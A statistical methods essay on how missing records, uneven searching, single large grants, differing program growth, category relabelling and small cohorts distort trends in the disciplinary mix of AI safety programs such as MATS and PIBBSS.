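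## When is a change over time real?

A submission limit is only one reason a discipline's share can change without any change in who does the research. Records also go missing, compilers search some years more thoroughly than others, one large grant dominates a year's total, and programs grow or rename their categories. Most trends that people quote about AI safety have at least one of these problems, but we can often estimate how much of the trend would remain without it.

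### Missing records

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the education of people who completed applications to cohorts 6.0 (summer 2024) through 10.0 (summer 2026).

| Cohort | Applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
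| 9.0 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

The doctoral share of MATS applicants rises for four cohorts and then drops from 28% to 8%. The drop does not show that academics lost interest in MATS, because the shares for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%. MATS left blank answers out of its breakdown but seems to have kept those people in the total, so the education of about a quarter of the applicants, some 550 people, is unknown.

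The true share is between 8%, if none of the 550 had a doctoral-level education, and 33%, if all of them did. That is about 180 to 730 people, compared with about 360 in cohort 9.0, so the number of doctoral applicants could have halved or doubled.

The usual shortcut of ignoring the blanks and dividing 8 by 75, which gives 11%, is probably wrong here because it assumes that people with blank answers are like everyone else. If a random quarter of the answers had gone missing, the bachelor's share would have dropped from 35% to about 26%. Instead it stayed at 35%, while the master's share fell four points and the doctoral share fell 20. The blanks probably belong mostly to doctoral applicants, perhaps because the new form worded that answer in a way the analysis code didn't recognise. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes a similar fault, since fixed, in which a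 software change silently emptied the columns for mentors' rankings and programming-test scores.

The doctoral share stayed at 28% only if 80% of the blank responses came from doctoral applicants. This seems more likely than a real fall of 20 points between one cohort and the next, but only the original forms could show which happened.

MATS also misdescribed its own table, writing that the bachelor's share had grown across cohorts and the doctoral share had shrunk modestly. In the table, the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rises by eight points before the incomplete last cohort. The bachelor's share could have ended higher than it started only if more than a third of the blanks belonged in that category.

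### Uneven searching

The dataset of 323 events on the history of AI safety has a different problem, because its compiler found far more events for recent years than for early ones. Its figures suggest that philosophy has almost disappeared from the field. The foundations and strategy group includes philosophical work on humanity's long-term risks, agent foundations and forecasting. Its share of events falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, when technical safety makes up about 60%.

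However, the first period has only nine events. Six of them (67%) are foundations and strategy events, and reclassifying one would move the share by 11 points. The last period has 82 events, not counting grants, and about five (6%) are of this kind. Their yearly number therefore rose from 0.7 over the first nine years to about 2 over the last two and a half. Their share fell because the compiler recorded so many events of other kinds.

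Some of those other events are there because of where the compiler looked. The compiler searched primary sources for recent years in much more detail than the retrospectives cover 2005–2015. Many of the research milestones for 2024 and 2025 come from a review of technical AI safety, which would rarely include a philosopher's paper on how much future generations matter. The extra searching therefore added mostly technical work.

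The two periods also contain different kinds of event. All five events from 2005 to 2012 are foundings of organisations, and papers and grants appear only from 2013. In the last period, foundings are about 28% of the events, and the rest include papers, laws and international summits. A fairer comparison would include only foundings and use a source that covers every year in the same way.

Even so, uneven searching can't explain the whole fall. The last period has about 77 events outside foundations and strategy. For foundations and strategy to have kept their 67% share, the compiler would have to have missed about 150 of their events, which is implausible. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where much of this philosophical work began, closed in 2024. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which started agent foundations, moved from technical research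 to communications and policy. If the compiler missed 15 foundations and strategy events, their share would be 21% instead of 6%. So the share probably fell a long way, but the 6% figure is unreliable. These shares classify events by research area, so they don't measure how many philosophers work in the field.

### One large grant

The $30 million grant to OpenAI distorts the trend in Open Philanthropy's technical funding. Without it, the total would have doubled between 2016 and 2017, to $13.2 million, instead of growing more than sixfold.

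A single large grant often distorts a year's shares in Open Philanthropy's data. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at about $257,000 and its average at $1.67 million. The average is 6.5 times the median because a few grants are very large. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the average is only 2.7 times the median, so one grant is less likely to distort a year's shares.

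McAleese attributes much of the variation in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals to multi-year grants. For example, an $11 million grant in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, was for five years. The database lists the full amount under 2021, though CHAI has until about 2026 to spend it.

This affects the disciplinary mix. For example, a hypothetical funder gives $4 million to computer science and $4 million to other disciplines each year. In the first year, it also gives a computer-science centre $10 million to spend over five years.

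| Computer science's share | Year 1 | Each of years 2–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grant booked in year 1 | 78% | 50% |
| Grant spread over five years | 60% | 60% |

Computer science seems to lose 28 points after the first year if the whole grant is booked at once, but nothing changes if the grant is spread over its term. Both methods are legitimate. Booking the grant at once shows what the funder decided in each year, while spreading it shows what researchers had to spend. Spreading is the better guide to who works in the field, since the centre's staff don't leave when the first year ends.

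Spreading requires the length of every grant, which typical database records don't give. It also makes the first few years look too small, because they leave out money still being spent from grants made before the records begin. And if the funder lost interest in computer science in year 2 and stopped its smaller grants, the centre's $2 million a year would partly hide that decision until year 5.

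An analyst who doesn't know how long each grant lasts can average each discipline's share over three years, or recalculate the trend without each year's largest grant. If law's share rises only because of one award to a law school, readers should know that before concluding that a funder has changed its policy.

### Programs that grow at different rates

Suppose a small program has 20 trainees, 90% of them from outside machine learning, and a large one has 60, 10% of them from outside. The large program then doubles to 120. The table shows the number of trainees from outside machine learning.

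| | Small program | Large program | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18 of 20 | 6 of 60 | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| After, same shares | 18 of 20 | 12 of 120 | 30 of 140 (21%) |
| After, large program broadens to 15% | 18 of 20 | 18 of 120 | 36 of 140 (26%) |

In the second row, the combined share falls from 30% to 21%, although both programs admit the same mix as before and the number of trainees from outside machine learning rises by six. In the third row, the combined share still falls even though the large program has become more open to other disciplines.

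A simple formula separates the two effects. Each program has a weight w, its share of all trainees, and a share p of its own trainees who come from outside machine learning. A bar means the average of the before and after values, and Δ means the change:

Change in combined share = Σ w̄ × Δp + Σ p̄ × Δw

The first sum is the change within programs, and the second is the change between them. In the third row, the large program's weight averages 80% and its share rises by five points, so the change within programs is +4.0 points. The change between programs is −8.3 points, because the small program's weight drops from 25% to 14%. The total is −4.3 points.

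The shares are invented, but the growth is realistic. MATS had 60 scholars in summer 2023 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*) and 120 in summer 2026. It has also moved to three fellowships a year. If the large program in the example ran three cohorts of 120 each year instead of two, and still took 10% from outside machine learning, the combined yearly share would fall from 16% to 14%.

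A change between programs is a real change. It matters to anyone concerned about who is entering the field, because newcomers are more likely to be machine-learning specialists than before. But neither program has become narrower, so new admissions rules at the large one would make little sense. Expanding the small program would work better. If it had also doubled, the combined share would have stayed at 30%. Growth at governance groups such as GovAI similarly lowered the technical share of AI safety staff.

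### New names for old categories

In spring 2024, MATS listed its summer mentors under six research tracks. For the following winter, it used five. The table shows the number of mentors named under each track.

| Track | Summer 2024 | Winter 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7 (29%) | 5 (15%) |
| Oversight and control | 7 (29%) | 10 (29%) |
| Evaluations | 5 (21%) | 7 (21%) |
| Governance | 2 (8%) | 6 (18%) |
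| Cooperative AI | 2 (8%) | – |
| Value alignment | 1 (4%) | – |
| Agency | – | 6 (18%) |
| Total | 24 | 34 |

Interpretability's share of mentors fell from 29% in the summer cohort to 15% in the winter cohort, partly because two mentors changed category. Alex Turner and Stephen Casper were under interpretability in the summer and under agency and evaluations in the winter. If they stay under interpretability, it has seven mentors in both cohorts and its share falls to 21%. The new labels therefore account for six of the 14 points, and growth in the other tracks accounts for the other eight.

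This assumes that Turner and Casper kept doing similar research, but one or both may have changed direction. The summer list is also incomplete, since MATS now says the cohort had about 40 mentors. MATS did plan to reduce interpretability, so some real decline is plausible, but the track lists exaggerate it.

Later changes to MATS's tracks make a longer series almost impossible. In MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, which covers winter 2027, a single "Empirical" track includes interpretability, control, oversight and evaluations. If MATS had used that track in winter 2024-25, it would have contained 22 of the 34 mentors, and the same people would have given an effective number of tracks of 2.1 instead of 4.7.

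MATS's website also applies newer names to older cohorts. Its current page on summer 2024 lists the tracks as technical governance, empirical, policy and strategy, theory, and compute governance. None of these names was on the track list that applicants saw that spring. MATS describes summer 2025 as having an "established five-track structure" on a page that lists seven current tracks. Archived copies of these pages are a better source for a time series.

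A new label can also come with a real change. MATS's *Autumn 2026* announced the program's first biosecurity track, so a count by track would rise from zero that autumn. Part of that rise may be relabelling, because seven of the nine biosecurity streams for winter 2027 also appear under Empirical, where a similar project would have been listed before. But one autumn stream models how well different measures would limit a pandemic, and another studies protective equipment and shelters. These would suit epidemiologists and engineers who might have found little to apply for in 2024.

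The best way to handle a series break like this is to code at least one cohort under both the old and the new categories. In the winter 2024-25 cohort, interpretability is 21% under the summer's labels and 15% under the winter's, so an analyst can mark the six-point difference on the chart as a break rather than a trend.

A series can also break because the people being measured change while the label stays the same. Three figures for doctorates at MATS, for example, rise steadily but cover different groups. Rocket and colleagues found that 13% of the scholars admitted in summer 2023 had a PhD. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 20% of respondents had one, though some may have finished it after leaving MATS. The table of applicants gives 28% at doctoral level among everyone who applied for winter 2025-26.

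### What a small cohort can show

Four of the 20 fellows in PIBBSS's first cohort, in 2022, came from physics and related fields. That 20% share is exact for the cohort, apart from any uncertainty in how fellows' fields were coded. It is less reliable as evidence of what sort of people PIBBSS tends to admit, because a few different applications or decisions could easily have changed it.

To estimate that uncertainty, statisticians treat the cohort as a random sample of the people the program might have admitted. For a share p of n people, the Wilson interval is

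(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.2 and n = 20, it runs from 8% to 42%. If a later cohort of 20 had eight physicists, their share would have doubled, yet the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 44.

Admissions aren't random draws, so these intervals are rough guides. A program that reserves four places for physicists will vary much less than the formula implies. A program that recruits by word of mouth could vary more, since one fellow might bring in three colleagues from the same department.

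MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* shows how unstable rates are in small groups. Two of 11 non-binary applicants (18%) met the mentors' standard in cohort 9.0, and one of 25 (4%) did in cohort 10.0. The intervals around these rates, 5–48% and 1–20%, overlap, so the drop is very weak evidence that MATS became harsher on non-binary applicants.

MATS's early cohorts were larger than PIBBSS's but still small for measuring change over time. The share of scholars with a PhD fell from 13% in summer 2023 to 10% the following winter, or from about eight people to six. Over the same period, the share with a PhD or in a PhD program rose from 23% to 28%. Each change amounts to a handful of people at most, which is weak evidence of a trend.

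Pooling several years narrows the interval. PIBBSS had 50 fellows from 2022 to 2024, and if ten of them were physicists, the interval would be 11–33%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take far more people. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 290 people in each of the two periods, or nearly 15 cohorts of 20 per period.

Testing many disciplines at once makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst tests seven disciplines at the 5% level and none has really changed, the chance that at least one seems to have changed is about 30%, assuming the tests are independent. This figure is only approximate because shares that add up to 100% aren't independent, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of a report that picks out the one discipline that moved.

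### Applicants and admissions

As with grants, a real fall in philosophers' share of a program's trainees could come from fewer philosophers applying or from the program rejecting more of them, so an analyst needs their share of applicants as well as their share of admissions.

The relationship is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of people in a group divided by the number outside it:

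Odds among people admitted = odds among applicants × (group's acceptance rate / everyone else's acceptance rate)

The first term on the right measures supply and the second measures selection. If 20 of 100 applicants are philosophers, the odds that an applicant is a philosopher are 20/80 = 0.25. If the program accepts philosophers at half the rate of other applicants, the odds among those admitted are 0.125, a share of 11%.

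MATS hasn't published applicants' disciplines, but its figures on gender show why both shares matter. In the table, "passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard, though MATS had to use a substitute measure for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0.

| Cohort | Women's share of applicants | Women's share of those who passed | Women's pass rate | Men's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 24% | 30% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
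| 8.0 | 27% | 21% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9.0 | 29% | 31% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10.0 | 31% | 28% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Women's share of applicants rose in every cohort, from 24% to 31%, but their share of those who passed ended slightly lower than it started. Many more women were applying, yet someone who saw only the second set of figures might conclude that MATS's efforts to attract them had failed.

The ratio of women to men among applicants rose by 40% between cohorts 7.0 and 10.0. Women's pass rate relative to men's fell by 38%, so the ratio of women to men among those who passed fell by 13% (1.40 × 0.62 = 0.87). The fall in women's relative pass rate could easily be chance, because only 14 women passed in cohort 7.0 and 30 in cohort 10.0. The figures also cover only the 54–62% of applicants in each cohort whose gender the analysis could use.

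The applicant share isn't a pure measure of supply either, because a program influences who applies. If a call for applications describes only machine-learning projects, most philosophers won't apply, and their low share of applicants will partly reflect the call. MATS acknowledges that its data can't separate its own influence on the applicant pool from outside changes.

Of the MATS data, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* comes closest to a disciplinary comparison. It covers the summer 2026 cohort by research track.

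| Track | Share of 2,203 applicants | Share of 126 offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 76% | 85% | 6.4 |
| Theory | 31% | 29% | 5.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 20% | 13% | 3.8 |
| Technical governance | 17% | 16% | 5.4 |
| Compute infrastructure | 13% | 5% | 2.2 |

People who chose policy and strategy were a fifth of applicants but about an eighth of those who received offers. If political scientists mostly chose that track, better outreach alone would help them less than it would help empirical researchers. But the shares add up to well over 100% because applicants could choose several tracks, so someone who chose both policy and empirical work counts under both, even if their offer came from an interpretability mentor.

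Acceptance rates can also hide the stage at which a group drops out. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, a ratio of 2.4. Among empirical applicants who reached the last stage, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%, a ratio of 1.8. MATS's conclusion that the streams don't see the two groups very differently is too strong, but earlier stages clearly produced part of the gap. If physicists had a low acceptance rate, MATS would need the same breakdown to know whether to change its scoring formula or talk to its mentors.

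Returning applicants also make the trend in supply harder to interpret. A physicist who applies to three successive cohorts counts as three applicants, so applications from physicists can increase even if no new physicists apply. Repeat applications will probably be more common with three cohorts a year.

MATS would need to ask about field of study in the same words each time to track any of this by discipline, but so far its forms have changed too much. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* had to analyze each cohort separately because the available application data differed between cohorts.
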